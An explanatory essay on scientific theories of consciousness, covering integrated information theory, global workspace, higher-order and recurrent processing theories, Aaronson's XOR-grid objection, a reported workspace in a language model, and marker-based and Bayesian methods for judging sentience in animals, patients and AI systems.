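Φ (phi) measures integration. It is roughly what a system loses when we cut it at its weakest point. For example, a system might consist of two lights, A and B, which are each either on or off and update once a second. To make a one-way cut from A to B, we replace any signal that B gets from A with a coin toss.

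Suppose each light copies the other. If A is on now, B will be on in a second, so B's next state carries one bit of information about A, the answer to one yes-or-no question. After a cut from A to B, B's next state depends on the coin instead, so that bit is lost. A cut from B to A also loses one bit.

If each light copies only itself, the pair can still store two bits. But neither light influences the other, so a cut in either direction changes nothing.

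In a one-way chain, a switch outside the system sets A, and B copies A. A cut from A to B loses 1 bit, but a cut from B to A loses nothing because B never sends A a signal, and only the least damaging cut counts.

| System | Cut from A to B | Cut from B to A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Each copies itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way chain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

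The cuts are one-way because Tononi and Koch require every part of a conscious system both to influence the rest and to respond to it. In the chain, B responds to the rest but does not influence it.

This toy version is simpler than any published one. In version 3.0 of the theory, Oizumi and colleagues compare the whole pattern of causes and effects before and after each cut, for both the past and the future and for every combination of parts. The current version, 4.0, which Larissa Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023, uses one measure to find which parts form a single system, then adds up the contributions of the causes and effects within that system and of the ways they overlap. The two zeros in the table stay zero in both versions, but the 1 is not an official value of Φ.

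The calculation is infeasible for a real brain. Two lights allow only two one-way cuts, but *n* parts allow 2ⁿ − 2. Ten parts allow 1,022 cuts, and 300 parts allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Theorists applying the theory to a brain therefore rely on simulations of small networks and on general features of the brain's wiring.

### Three theories without a number

Suppose you are reading in the kitchen when smoke rises from a pan. Your eyes and the visual parts of your brain register it. The other three theories differ on what else has to happen before you consciously see the smoke.

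According to **global workspace theory**, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, information about the smoke must compete for a place in a workspace of limited capacity, from which it reaches many specialized processes at once. You can then mention the smoke, remember it and get up to turn off the gas. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards a comparative science of emotion* that the brain's specialized modules are quick and do well in familiar situations, but a new problem may need several of them to share information, which the workspace allows.

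According to **higher-order theory**, you consciously see smoke only if you also represent yourself as seeing it. David Rosenthal, the theory's best-known defender, thinks this requires a thought about the perception, though you don't need to notice the thought. Other versions require something less sophisticated than a thought.

According to **recurrent processing theory**, you consciously see the smoke if later visual areas send signals about it back to earlier ones. The theory requires neither a workspace nor any representation of yourself. If Victor Lamme is right, you could consciously see the smoke and go on reading without ever being able to say that you had seen it.

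### Four systems and their verdicts

The theories differ widely in what they imply about the human cerebellum, a bee, a feed-forward network and a computer that simulates a brain. In a feed-forward network, signals pass from one layer to the next and never return, as in the one-way chain of lights. Engineers have used such networks to read postcodes and find cats in photographs. The brain simulation reproduces every neuron of a person who is awake.

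| System | Integrated information | Global workspace | Higher-order | Recurrent processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | Little or none | No | No | No |
| Bee | Probably some | Yes, if it has a small workspace | Only if a simple kind of self-representation is enough | Probably |
| Feed-forward network | None | Probably not | Possible in principle | No |
| Simulated brain | Next to none | Yes, if function is enough | Yes, if function is enough | Yes, if simulated loops count |

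Tononi and Koch give most of the verdicts in the first column. Most of the others follow from what each theory requires, and its defenders could dispute some of them.

All four theories imply that the cerebellum has little or no experience. The integrated information, workspace and recurrent processing theories imply this because of how the cerebellum is wired. Higher-order theorists look for self-representation, which nobody has found there.

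The theories disagree about bees. Tononi and Koch note that a bee's neurons form feedback circuits up to ten times as dense as those in the human cortex. That makes a Φ of zero unlikely, but they leave open whether the relevant part of the bee's brain is organized more like our cortex or our cerebellum. Paul and colleagues mention a proposal that bees have a miniature workspace. They also describe a long dispute among higher-order theorists about animals. Before he adopted workspace theory, Peter Carruthers held that most animals probably have no experience because they can't represent their own mental states in the right way. Others think a much simpler kind of self-representation is enough.

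In integrated information theory, a feed-forward network has a Φ of zero however large it is. The input layer depends entirely on what comes from outside and the output layer influences nothing else in the network, so neither can belong to an integrated system. The same reasoning excludes the layers next to them, and so on until none is left. Higher-order theories give no such reason to rule out consciousness in the network, since a later layer might represent what an earlier one is doing.

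### Physical causes or functions

For any network with feedback, an engineer could in principle build a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time, though it would usually need many more parts. Tononi and Koch conclude from their theory that a feed-forward copy of your brain could answer questions exactly as you would and yet experience nothing.

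Someone who defines consciousness by responsiveness has to disagree, because the copy responds just as well as you do, but a workspace theorist doesn't have to. "Function" can mean what a system does as seen from outside or how its internal processes work together. The copy has the same function as your brain only in the first sense. Its later layers can't send anything back to its earlier ones, so it may well lack a workspace.

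The conflict over the simulated brain is harder to resolve, because a good simulation also reproduces the brain's internal processes. When a simulated neuron fires, it affects other simulated neurons just as a real one would. If consciousness depends on such processes, the simulation meets the requirements for consciousness.

Tononi and Koch answer that simulating a brain doesn't produce experience, just as simulating a star doesn't bend the space around the computer. In their view, experience depends on the physical causes at work in the machine. Each transistor connects to only a few others, and Tononi and Koch suspect that the hardware breaks up into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ. By the same reasoning, a machine whose physical parts influenced one another as neurons do might be conscious, even if it ran no simulation.

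The comparison with the star illustrates Tononi and Koch's position but doesn't support it. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, but a simulated pocket calculator does add numbers. We can't tell whether experience is more like rain or addition without already knowing what kind of thing it is. Tononi and Koch's reason for their position is their first postulate, that only a system's real effects on itself can support experience. A functionalist can accept this and reply that the program's states have real effects too, because they change what the machine does next. The two sides would still disagree about whether to analyse the machine at the level of its program or its transistors.

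Pockett (2014), in *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing*, uses an older distinction between *process* theories, on which consciousness depends on what the brain's representations do, and *vehicle* theories, on which it depends on what they physically are. She classes integrated information theory as a process theory and objects that information is abstract. A copy of Dante's *Inferno* carries information, but it is only paper and ink. Her reading may be fair to the theory's early slogan that consciousness is integrated information, but it doesn't fit what Tononi and Koch say about simulations, since a process theorist should expect the same process to have the same experience in any material.

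The disagreement about the bee depends less on this choice. Higher-order and recurrent processing theorists could agree that only function matters and still disagree about which function a bee needs to be conscious.

### A grid that outscores people

Aaronson tried to refute integrated information theory by calculation. He described a system that takes a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and works out its value at a series of points. If the numbers are 2, 1 and 3, the polynomial is 2 + x + 3x², and its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 16 and 32. (Aaronson uses arithmetic in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, but the principle is the same.) Changing any one of the coefficients changes all three values.

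This kind of system integrates information very well, because however you divide it, each side depends on the other about as much as possible. DVD players use the same mathematics, with a few extra values, to reconstruct data that a scratch has destroyed. Aaronson calculated that with about 100 trillion numbers, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain, although the system does nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

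Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, summed up his objection to the theory by saying that "the brain might be an expander, but not every expander is a brain". An expander is a network in which each part has only a few connections, yet every large group of parts has many connections to the rest. Aaronson pointed out that his objection therefore holds even though real circuits can't easily connect every part to every other part.

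Tononi accepted the result and, according to Aaronson, replied that a system doesn't even need to be an expander to be conscious, and that a flat square grid of XOR gates would be. An XOR gate is a simple electronic part that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Aaronson estimates that a grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. A grid of 100 by 100 gates would score about 100, while the same 10,000 gates in a single line would score next to nothing, because one cut divides a line. (Aaronson's simplified measure adds the losses in both directions, so it would give the one-way chain of lights a score of 1 rather than 0, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) A large enough grid would therefore score higher than the human brain, whatever the brain's score is.

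Tononi meant a grid of physically wired gates, not a program that simulates one. So if the theory is true, a large enough grid has more experience than you do, while a computer running a perfect simulation of your brain has almost none.

### What an absurd verdict proves

Most people who hear about the grid think there must be a mistake. Tononi replied that people once found it equally obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth.

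Aaronson replied with an analogy. Suppose a man claims that physicists have misunderstood temperature, and that his better thermometer shows boiling water is colder than ice. His thermometer must be measuring something else, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Aaronson thinks a theory that counts error-correcting codes as conscious is likewise describing something other than consciousness.

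This works only if the grid is as clear a case as ice. Aaronson's own list of things that are clearly not conscious includes a rock, a wall, Microsoft Word and the codes used in DVD players, and few people have thought about the last of these. Schwitzgebel teaches the word "experience" through lists of examples that don't mention logic gates. Someone who has learned the word from those lists and then calls a grid conscious is making a very surprising claim, but isn't misusing the word.

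We can still have good reason to reject a surprising claim. Aaronson says he is far more confident that his toaster is not conscious than he is of any of the postulates, so if they imply that it is conscious, he would rather give up a postulate. Tononi is more confident of the postulates and draws the opposite conclusion from the same calculation. Neither has made a logical mistake, so the question is how each can support his starting point.

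Tononi argued from the experience of staring at a blank wall, in which you see many places at once, each above or below, near or far from the others. He said that something physical must account for this structure, and that the causes and effects in a grid are arranged in the same way. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall doesn't. He also asked why the same reasoning doesn't show that a line of gates is conscious, since a rope looks just as orderly.

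McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, proposes a reasonable standard for such cases. If a theory moves the usual boundary between conscious and unconscious things, its defenders should have independent evidence for the new boundary, such as signs of consciousness in something people had thought unconscious. (McFadden has a rival theory, which identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field.) Copernicus's followers eventually had such evidence when Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as it would if it circled the Sun. It is hard to imagine equivalent evidence for a grid of XOR gates, which can only switch on and off. The case that the grid has experience rests on the theory's success with human beings, where other theories can explain many of the same facts.

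The grid may also be a counterexample to only part of the theory. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, separates the claim that Φ measures integration from the claim that integrated systems are the conscious ones, and he thinks the first claim is false. If he is right, someone could keep the second claim and look for a better measure of integration, on which the grid might score low.

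Aaronson's own example supports this. In his first attempt, every way of dividing the system tied for the weakest, which left Φ undefined in the version of the theory he was using. He fixed this by making half of the outputs duplicates of the other half. This made the system less integrated in any ordinary sense, but gave it a definite and very large Φ.

### Too loose or too strict

Workspace theorists haven't said exactly how much broadcasting a workspace needs, which is partly why nobody has used a calculation like Aaronson's against them. But this also makes their theory hard to apply beyond humans. A theory based on human beings describes the human case in some detail, and to apply it to other systems we have to decide which details matter. If we require very few, many simple devices count as conscious, and if we require them all, only humans do. The philosopher Henry Shevlin called this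 the *specificity problem* in 2021. Carruthers raises the same problem about mice, whose version of a workspace resembles ours in some ways but not others.

On a loose reading, a global workspace is anything that pools information and passes it on. McFadden shows that this would include the bloodstream, which collects hormones and other chemical signals from all over the body and delivers them to every organ; the air in a room, which carries what one person says to everyone within earshot; and computer memory and the internet, which make information from many sources widely available.

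A workspace theorist will say that this leaves out most of the theory. The bloodstream doesn't select one message over the others, and the air in a room doesn't select which remark people hear next. That is a good reply to McFadden's examples, but if we require selection, we could also require other features of the human case, and it isn't clear where to stop. In humans, a stimulus that becomes conscious sets off a late, sudden burst of activity across the brain, in which the frontal and parietal areas of the cortex play a special part. Paul and colleagues distinguish a broad version of the theory, on which any similar organization is enough, from a narrow one that requires those parts of the cortex. A crow that uses an unfamiliar tool may be conscious on the broad version, but the narrow version gives us no reason to think it is, because it has no such cortex.

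The problem affects the other theories too. A printer that reports it is out of paper represents its own state, in a way. If we require an explicit thought such as "I am seeing smoke", we exclude newborn babies as well as printers. A central heating system has a feedback loop, but presumably no recurrent processing theorist thinks it is conscious.

More experiments on adult humans would not be enough to solve this, because they can't show which features of the human case all experience requires, as Block argued with Commander Data. Integrated information theory largely avoids the difficulty because its definition of Φ isn't specific to brains, but for the same reason its defenders can't dismiss the grid. When theorists say more exactly what experience requires, it becomes easier to build a strange system that meets those requirements.

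### A workspace in a language model

The specificity problem became more pressing in July 2026, when researchers reported something like a workspace in Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It works in layers, each adding to the results of the one before.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of this activity that the model was disposed to express in words. They calculated how a small change in a middle layer would alter the words the model was likely to produce, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gave a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word. *J-space* is their name for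 the activity that a few of these patterns can account for.

The researchers had chosen the patterns only because of their connection with speech, but the patterns also seemed to play a part in reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. It gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency. Yet when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another experiment, the model had to copy out a sentence while working out 3² − 2 "in its head", and the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared although it wrote neither. With the strongest patterns removed, the model still wrote fluently but was much worse at problems that take several steps.

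Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between holding your posture, which you do without attention, and planning where to go shopping. The comparison concerns what Block called access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experience.

They found no clearly separate modules of the kind that a workspace is supposed to connect. They also note that while the model prepares each word, information runs only forwards through the layers, whereas in a brain it goes round in loops. The model does read its own words before it adds the next one, which makes a kind of loop, but one much slower and narrower than those in a brain.

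Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. Their theory predicts that a brain has special cells for the workspace, and the model has no such dedicated units, but they think this hardly matters to whether a machine can be conscious. They call the model's lack of loops a key difference, though successive layers may serve some of the same functions. They also note that the model has no body, no lasting memory of what has happened to it, and nothing like the brainstem systems that keep us awake.

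Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, are more cautious. They accept that some of the model's internal states are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. But these states might each work through their own separate mechanism rather than as parts of one system. They also point out that the researchers selected patterns for their influence on what the model says, so finding that influence is not so surprising. That selection doesn't account for the result of the Spanish experiment, in which changing a pattern affected some tasks but not others.

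If the model has a workspace, whether that implies experience depends on the theory. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace, so a close enough match to the workspace they describe would mean the model is conscious. If recurrent processing theory is true, the lack of loops within the layers is strong evidence against experience. On a higher-order theory, the answer depends on whether the model represents its own states. The researchers found the pattern for "damn" after the model failed to suppress a thought as instructed. This may be a sign of such self-representation, but the model could also have learned it from what people write when they fail. Under integrated information theory, the discovery is irrelevant because the chips have almost no Φ whatever program they run.

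Butlin and his co-authors explain why even someone who accepts workspace theory for humans might hesitate to apply it to the model. Researchers developed the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, both of which occur in living brains. If experience also requires living cells, or a connection with a body or with emotions, these comparisons would not reveal it. They now consider experience in the model modestly more likely than they did before, but remain very uncertain.

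Dehaene and Naccache expect some critics to draw the opposite conclusion, that workspace theory is false because the model has a workspace and obviously has no experience. This is Aaronson's argument about the grid with a different example, and it is weaker here. Nothing about a grid of XOR gates suggests experience to anyone who doesn't already hold integrated information theory. But a language model reasons and talks about itself, and people who have studied it closely disagree about whether it might be conscious. Its talk isn't good evidence that it is, since it learned to talk from us. Still, a critic who uses the model to refute workspace theory needs to know that the model has no experience, and the experiments on the J-space can't establish that.

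## Judging consciousness by markers without a settled theory

Doctors diagnosed and treated hepatitis C before anyone had identified the virus. They called it "non-A, non-B hepatitis" and recognized it by an inflamed liver, the patient's history and the absence of any other explanation. No single sign was conclusive, but several together were good enough to act on. Shea and Bayne (2010) use this example in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* to argue that we can look for experience in much the same way, using *markers*, observable features that are evidence of experience but don't define it. Markers could help us judge whether a crab or an unresponsive patient has experiences, even while theorists disagree about what consciousness is.

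### Birch's three options

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) distinguishes three ways to find out whether an animal such as a bee is conscious. A *theory-heavy* approach applies a complete theory of human consciousness to the bee. A *theory-neutral* approach assumes no theory and relies on similarities between bees and people. Birch rejects both in favour of a *theory-light* approach, which makes one modest assumption about what experience does.

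The trouble with the theory-heavy approach is that the best-supported conditions are also the hardest to meet. We have good evidence that a complete human workspace is enough for experience, because people who have one can tell us what they experience. But no other animal has all of it. If we require only part of it, more animals qualify, but we have weaker evidence that the part is enough for experience.

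Björn Merker argues that the midbrain, which lies beneath the cortex, is enough for experience. Insects have a structure that does a similar job, so Andrew Barron and Colin Klein concluded in 2016 that insects are conscious. Merker relies heavily on children born with severe damage to the cortex. Their carers told him that the children recognized people and reacted to them with emotion, but the children can't report any experience, and most have some cortex left. People with blindsight also have a working midbrain, yet they report no experience in their blind field. Barron and Klein also cite studies of people coming round from an anaesthetic, but one of the main studies counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on request, which only shows that they were responsive.

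Michael Tye tried to do without a theory. He argues that if pain makes people behave in a certain way, and a crab behaves the same way in the same circumstances, we may infer that the crab is in pain too, unless we have reason to think its behaviour has a different cause. The exception is essential because a rat's spinal cord, once disconnected from the brain, still learns to avoid things that harm it, as people do, and so does a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Birch says we shouldn't infer pain from the worm's learning without further thought, though he doesn't claim to know that it feels nothing.

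So Tye has to say which differences from humans block the inference. He says the lack of a cortex doesn't, citing the same group of children that Merker studied. Birch concludes that nobody can avoid theory altogether, because without a theory we can't tell which similarities and differences matter.

### What conscious perception helps people do

Birch's own assumption is the *facilitation hypothesis*, that we find it easier to do a number of things with what we perceive consciously than with what we perceive unconsciously. Defenders of most theories could accept this, because it doesn't specify how the brain produces experience. Researchers can find out which abilities conscious perception helps in people (Birch suggests three) and then look for the same group in animals.

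The first is *trace conditioning*. A person hears a tone and, a second later, feels a puff of air on her eye. After enough repetitions, she blinks just in time for the puff. Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned this only if they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. If the tone was still playing when the puff came, even people who hadn't noticed the connection learned to blink. Other researchers confirmed the first result, but one team failed to confirm the second.

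The second is learning quickly that a rule has been reversed. In a 2018 experiment by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, arrowheads appeared on a screen before a target, and participants indicated which side the target was on. The arrowheads biased people's answers towards the side they pointed to, even when masked. But when the experimenters reversed the relation between arrowheads and targets, only people who had consciously seen the arrowheads adapted within a block of 100 trials.

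The third is learning connections between different senses, for which the evidence is less clear. When we watch someone speak, their lip movements can change which syllable we hear. T. D. Palmer and Ashley Ramsey found that this effect disappeared when participants weren't conscious of the lips. Another team later reported that people could learn to connect sounds and pictures without being conscious of either, though some participants may have heard a sound without recognizing it as a name.

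Bees can do something like all three.

| Ability | What bees do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Honeybees learn that a smell predicts sugar about five seconds later | The smell may linger, and nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap |
| Rapid reversal | Bees soon switch when the colour that meant nectar no longer does | Nobody has tested whether masking the colour stops this |
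| Connecting senses | Bumblebees trained to find food at a circle of scent then prefer a circle they can see | The connection may be innate |

Bumblebees can also judge time. The longer the interval between one drop of sugar and the next (6, 12 or 36 seconds), the longer they waited before trying for the second. This makes it more plausible that bees could learn the gap in trace conditioning.

Birch accepts the sceptic's objection that an engineer could build a robot with these abilities and nobody would think it conscious, and he proposes an experiment to answer it. Researchers would try to mask a stimulus so that the bee perceives it only unconsciously. If the mask removed all three abilities at once but left simpler kinds of learning intact, as masking seems to do in people, that would be evidence both that the mask works and that the abilities depend on conscious perception. Nobody had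 done this with bees when Birch wrote, and he took no position on whether they are conscious.

Such a result would show that bees have two kinds of perception that differ in the same ways as our conscious and unconscious perception. A critic could still doubt that the kind resembling our conscious perception is conscious in bees. Birch says that this critic is objecting to any use of cognitive science to study consciousness, even in people. But in people, reports connect the abilities with experience, while for bees we have to assume that the connection holds. That assumption is still theoretical, though much smaller than a complete theory.

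The hypothesis also rules out from the start any view on which conscious perception makes no difference to what a creature can do, since no ability could then be a sign of it. Birch thinks such views have trouble explaining why we can report what we perceive consciously but not what we perceive unconsciously.

### Tests that agree with one another

Shea and Bayne would assume even less than Birch. They start with people who can report their experiences, and collect many tests whose results differ between conscious and unconscious perception, or between waking and anaesthesia. Then they check whether the tests agree. A group of tests forms what they call a *nomological cluster* if people who pass one pass the others more often than chance, and if we can use some results to predict the rest.

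The best explanation of such a cluster may be a single property that produces all the results, as the hepatitis C virus produces the signs of the disease. Philosophers call such a category a *natural kind*. Dirt isn't one, because dirty things needn't have anything else in common. If experience is a natural kind, a cluster of tests can correct the tests we started with. Report would then be evidence that other tests could outweigh.

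Patients in a vegetative state are the main application. Shea and Bayne suggest several tests that don't require a patient to speak or move on command:

- A patient who learns to blink at the right moment after a tone has stopped has probably noticed the connection between the tone and the puff of air. If she learns only when the two overlap, that is some evidence that she hasn't.
- Someone who hears "The creak came from a beam in the ceiling" may think of a stream until she reaches "beam". Sentences like this produce extra activity in the brain's language areas, and in healthy volunteers even moderate sedation abolishes it. Three of 17 vegetative patients showed the extra activity.
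- When people count how often they hear their own name, one of the brain's electrical responses to it is larger than when they merely listen. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues found this difference in a group of 14 minimally conscious patients but not in eight vegetative ones.

None of these tests is convincing alone. Shea and Bayne would first check whether the tests agree in healthy people who are awake, asleep or anaesthetized, and then whether they agree in patients. Sleep changes much more than consciousness, so a response that disappears during sleep may depend on being awake rather than on having experience.

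Shea and Bayne consider the objection that all these tests depend on reports. We trust the blinking test because people who pass it can usually tell us about the tone and the puff. So perhaps passing it is evidence only that a patient could report an experience, and the test is no evidence about patients who have lost that ability. Shea and Bayne answer that this would follow only if consciousness were defined by reports. Doctors first noticed hepatitis in people who were visibly ill, but they can also find the virus in people who aren't.

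This is a good answer if the property behind the cluster is experience. But the property could instead be access, in Block's sense, since nearly all the tests require the patient to use information. A patient with experience and very little access would fail those tests. Agreement among the tests shows that they measure the same thing, but we need a further reason to think it is experience.

Shea and Bayne are more confident about patients than about other species. Patients share a recent ancestry with healthy people, so features that occur together in one human brain probably occur together in others. They admit that the method would be extremely difficult to apply to robots, and perhaps even to octopuses.

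### Outwards from healthy adults

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues proposed a way to extend the method one step at a time. They ask how many conscious systems a test misses and how many unconscious systems it wrongly passes. A command-following test rarely passes an unconscious patient, but it misses conscious patients who are deaf or don't understand the words. With some AI systems, the test may rarely miss a conscious system but often pass unconscious ones, because such systems might follow commands whether or not they have experience. We therefore have to work out a test's accuracy again for each new kind of system.

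In their scheme, researchers begin with healthy adults and keep the tests that agree with one another and with what people report. They then apply these tests to a neighbouring group, such as infants or sedated adults, and may add a new test that makes sense only there. If three of four tests still agree but the fourth doesn't, they trust the fourth less, perhaps even for healthy adults. Then they move on to the next group. Similarly, the builders of the first thermometers checked them against what felt hot or cold, and now we use thermometers to correct our sense of touch.

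It isn't obvious which groups are neighbours. A newborn baby is closer in ancestry to an adult human than an octopus is, but an adult octopus may behave more like an adult human in some ways. Bayne and colleagues suggest leaving this open and revising the order as we learn what consciousness depends on.

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, object to the order suggested by Bayne and colleagues, which places animals, especially invertebrates, far from humans. They think researchers should include many animals from the beginning. Animals move around and make choices, so there is more to test than in a patient who lies still. Researchers can also compare hundreds of species at different ages. There are many more tests for animals than Bayne and colleagues consider, including tests of learning, planning, and the ability to judge one's own knowledge,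 and tests for signs of dreaming, such as the changing skin patterns of a sleeping octopus.

Running more tests on more species seems like good advice for finding clusters, because it makes it easier to see which results go together. But animals can't tell us whether a cluster has anything to do with experience, so we still need tests that also work on people who can report their experiences.

### Crabs, octopuses and the law

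In 2020, the UK government asked a team led by Birch whether cephalopods (such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps) can feel pain and so deserve protection under animal welfare law. The team's report, *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021), draws on more than 300 studies. It defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, hunger or joy.

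The team used eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system and the effects of drugs on it:

1. The animal has nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the two.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own brain chemicals change how it responds to harm.

The other four concern what the animal does:

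5. It weighs a threat or injury against a possible reward.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending the exact spot where it has been hurt.
7. It learns to associate harm with something else, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. It values a painkiller or anaesthetic when it is injured.

In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump and colleagues (2022) report high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five criteria.

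| Animals | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives, clawed lobsters, crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

An animal that meets few criteria hasn't necessarily failed the others. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* explains that when the team found a criterion unmet, the reason was always a lack of evidence rather than clear evidence of failure. Researchers have studied octopuses far more than shrimps. The team therefore advised the government to protect all cephalopods and decapods.

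The government agreed and extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to both groups after the review, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Decapods and cephalopods to be recognised as sentient beings under UK law*. The bill became law in 2022. The law set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to the welfare of sentient animals, and it requires ministers to respond to those reports, but it doesn't ban any particular treatment of lobsters.

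The eight criteria are a checklist, and Birch had warned a year earlier that a checklist is weaker evidence than markers known to go together. He had also said that lists of pain markers depend on assumptions about what conscious pain is for. The eighth criterion, for example, relies on our expecting an injured crab to value a painkiller if pain is unpleasant and the drug relieves it. That assumption is reasonable, but it is part of a theory of pain. Counting criteria also gives the same weight to having certain nerve cells as to seeking out a painkiller, though seeking out a painkiller seems much better evidence.

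Still, the government could not avoid a decision, since leaving crabs out would also have been one. Birch recommends proportionate precautions when the evidence of experience is incomplete. Whether a precaution is proportionate depends on how burdensome it is and how likely the animal is to suffer, so even a rough probability would help.

### What a marker is worth

Suppose that before looking at the evidence, we think there is a 30% chance that a certain animal has experience. Suppose also that a marker is four times as likely in an animal with experience as in one without. To see how finding the marker should change our estimate, we can imagine 1,000 such animals.

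| | With experience | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 300 | 700 |
| Show the marker | 240 (80%) | 140 (20%) |
| Lack the marker | 60 | 560 |

Altogether, 380 animals show the marker, and 240 of these have experience. So if our animal shows it, the probability of experience rises from 0.30 to 240/380, or 0.63. A second marker of the same strength would raise it to 0.87 if the two markers are independent.

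This reasoning is called *Bayesian*, after Thomas Bayes. We turn the first probability into odds (here 0.30 to 0.70), multiply the odds by the ratio (here 4), and turn the result back into a probability.

Farisco, Pennartz and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, prefer "indicator" to "criterion" because a patient who lacks an indicator may still be conscious. Similarly, 60 of the 620 animals without the marker have experience. But the marker's absence does lower the probability of experience, from 0.30 to 0.10. If nobody has looked for the marker, the probability should stay at 0.30, which is why it mattered that shrimps hadn't failed the tests.

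It is hard to know what numbers to use in this simple calculation. In people, researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing trials in which participants report seeing something with trials in which they don't. To do the same for crabs, we would already need to know which ones have experience. The ratio of 4 is therefore at best an informed guess, but writing it down helps others say where they disagree.

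### When the theories disagree

Researchers have mostly taken their markers for AI systems from theories of consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists 14 indicators drawn from workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories, among others. One is a workspace with limited capacity, and another is a mechanism that checks which of the system's perceptions are reliable. Most of the indicators concern how a system works internally, so it can't meet them just by talking about its feelings. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

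The indicator method rests on the assumption that the right computations are enough for experience, whatever the machine is made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that not everyone accepts this. In a 2025 revision of the method, Butlin, Long and a larger group explained how meeting an indicator should change our confidence that a system is conscious. This leaves open how much to trust each theory, which two projects from 2026 try to include in the calculation.

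The first is the Digital Consciousness Model (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*). It includes 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories and others are informal views, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you talk to it. Each stance gives different weight to 20 general features, such as intelligence or similarity to living things. The evidence for these features comes from 206 indicators. For example, a system's score on a set of visual puzzles is evidence of intelligence, and being made mainly of carbon compounds is evidence of biological similarity.

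Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each indicator, except where the answer was obvious. The model then calculated a probability of consciousness for each stance. To combine these probabilities, the team asked around 30 experts how plausible they found each stance, and gave more weight to those they rated more plausible.

Overall, the evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but not decisively, and on some stances it was in favour. It strongly supported consciousness in chickens, and even more strongly in humans. The evidence against consciousness was much stronger for ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s, than for the language models. Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities. The results also don't automatically apply to later language models, which experts would have to rate afresh.

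Chandaria and colleagues arrange the theories by the kind of organization they consider essential.

| Level | What matters for experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the system does in response to what happens to it | Behaviourism |
| Computational | How it processes information | Global workspace theory |
| Causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | Integrated information theory |
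| Organism | How a living body regulates and maintains itself | Theories that tie experience to life |
| Organism and environment | How the body and its surroundings interact | Theories that treat perception as part of bodily action |

Two systems that match at one level in the table also match at every level above it, but they may differ at lower levels. For instance, the feed-forward copy of your brain that Tononi and Koch describe matches you only at the first level. Evidence about lower levels therefore carries more weight, because a system that resembled us there would also satisfy theories that require a match only at higher levels. Theories that require a particular material add a further condition at one or more levels.

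The overall probability is an average across the levels, weighted by how likely we think each is to be the one that matters. The choice of weights can change the result a lot. Suppose two people agree about everything a language model does, and agree that it is 90% likely to be conscious if only behaviour matters and 5% likely if the organization of a living body matters. One gives the first view a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and gets 0.73. The other uses 0.1 and 0.9, and gets about 0.14.

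Chandaria and colleagues found the same with their full model. Its results for current language models ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and weighted the levels. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the results are to the assumptions, not how likely the models are to be conscious.

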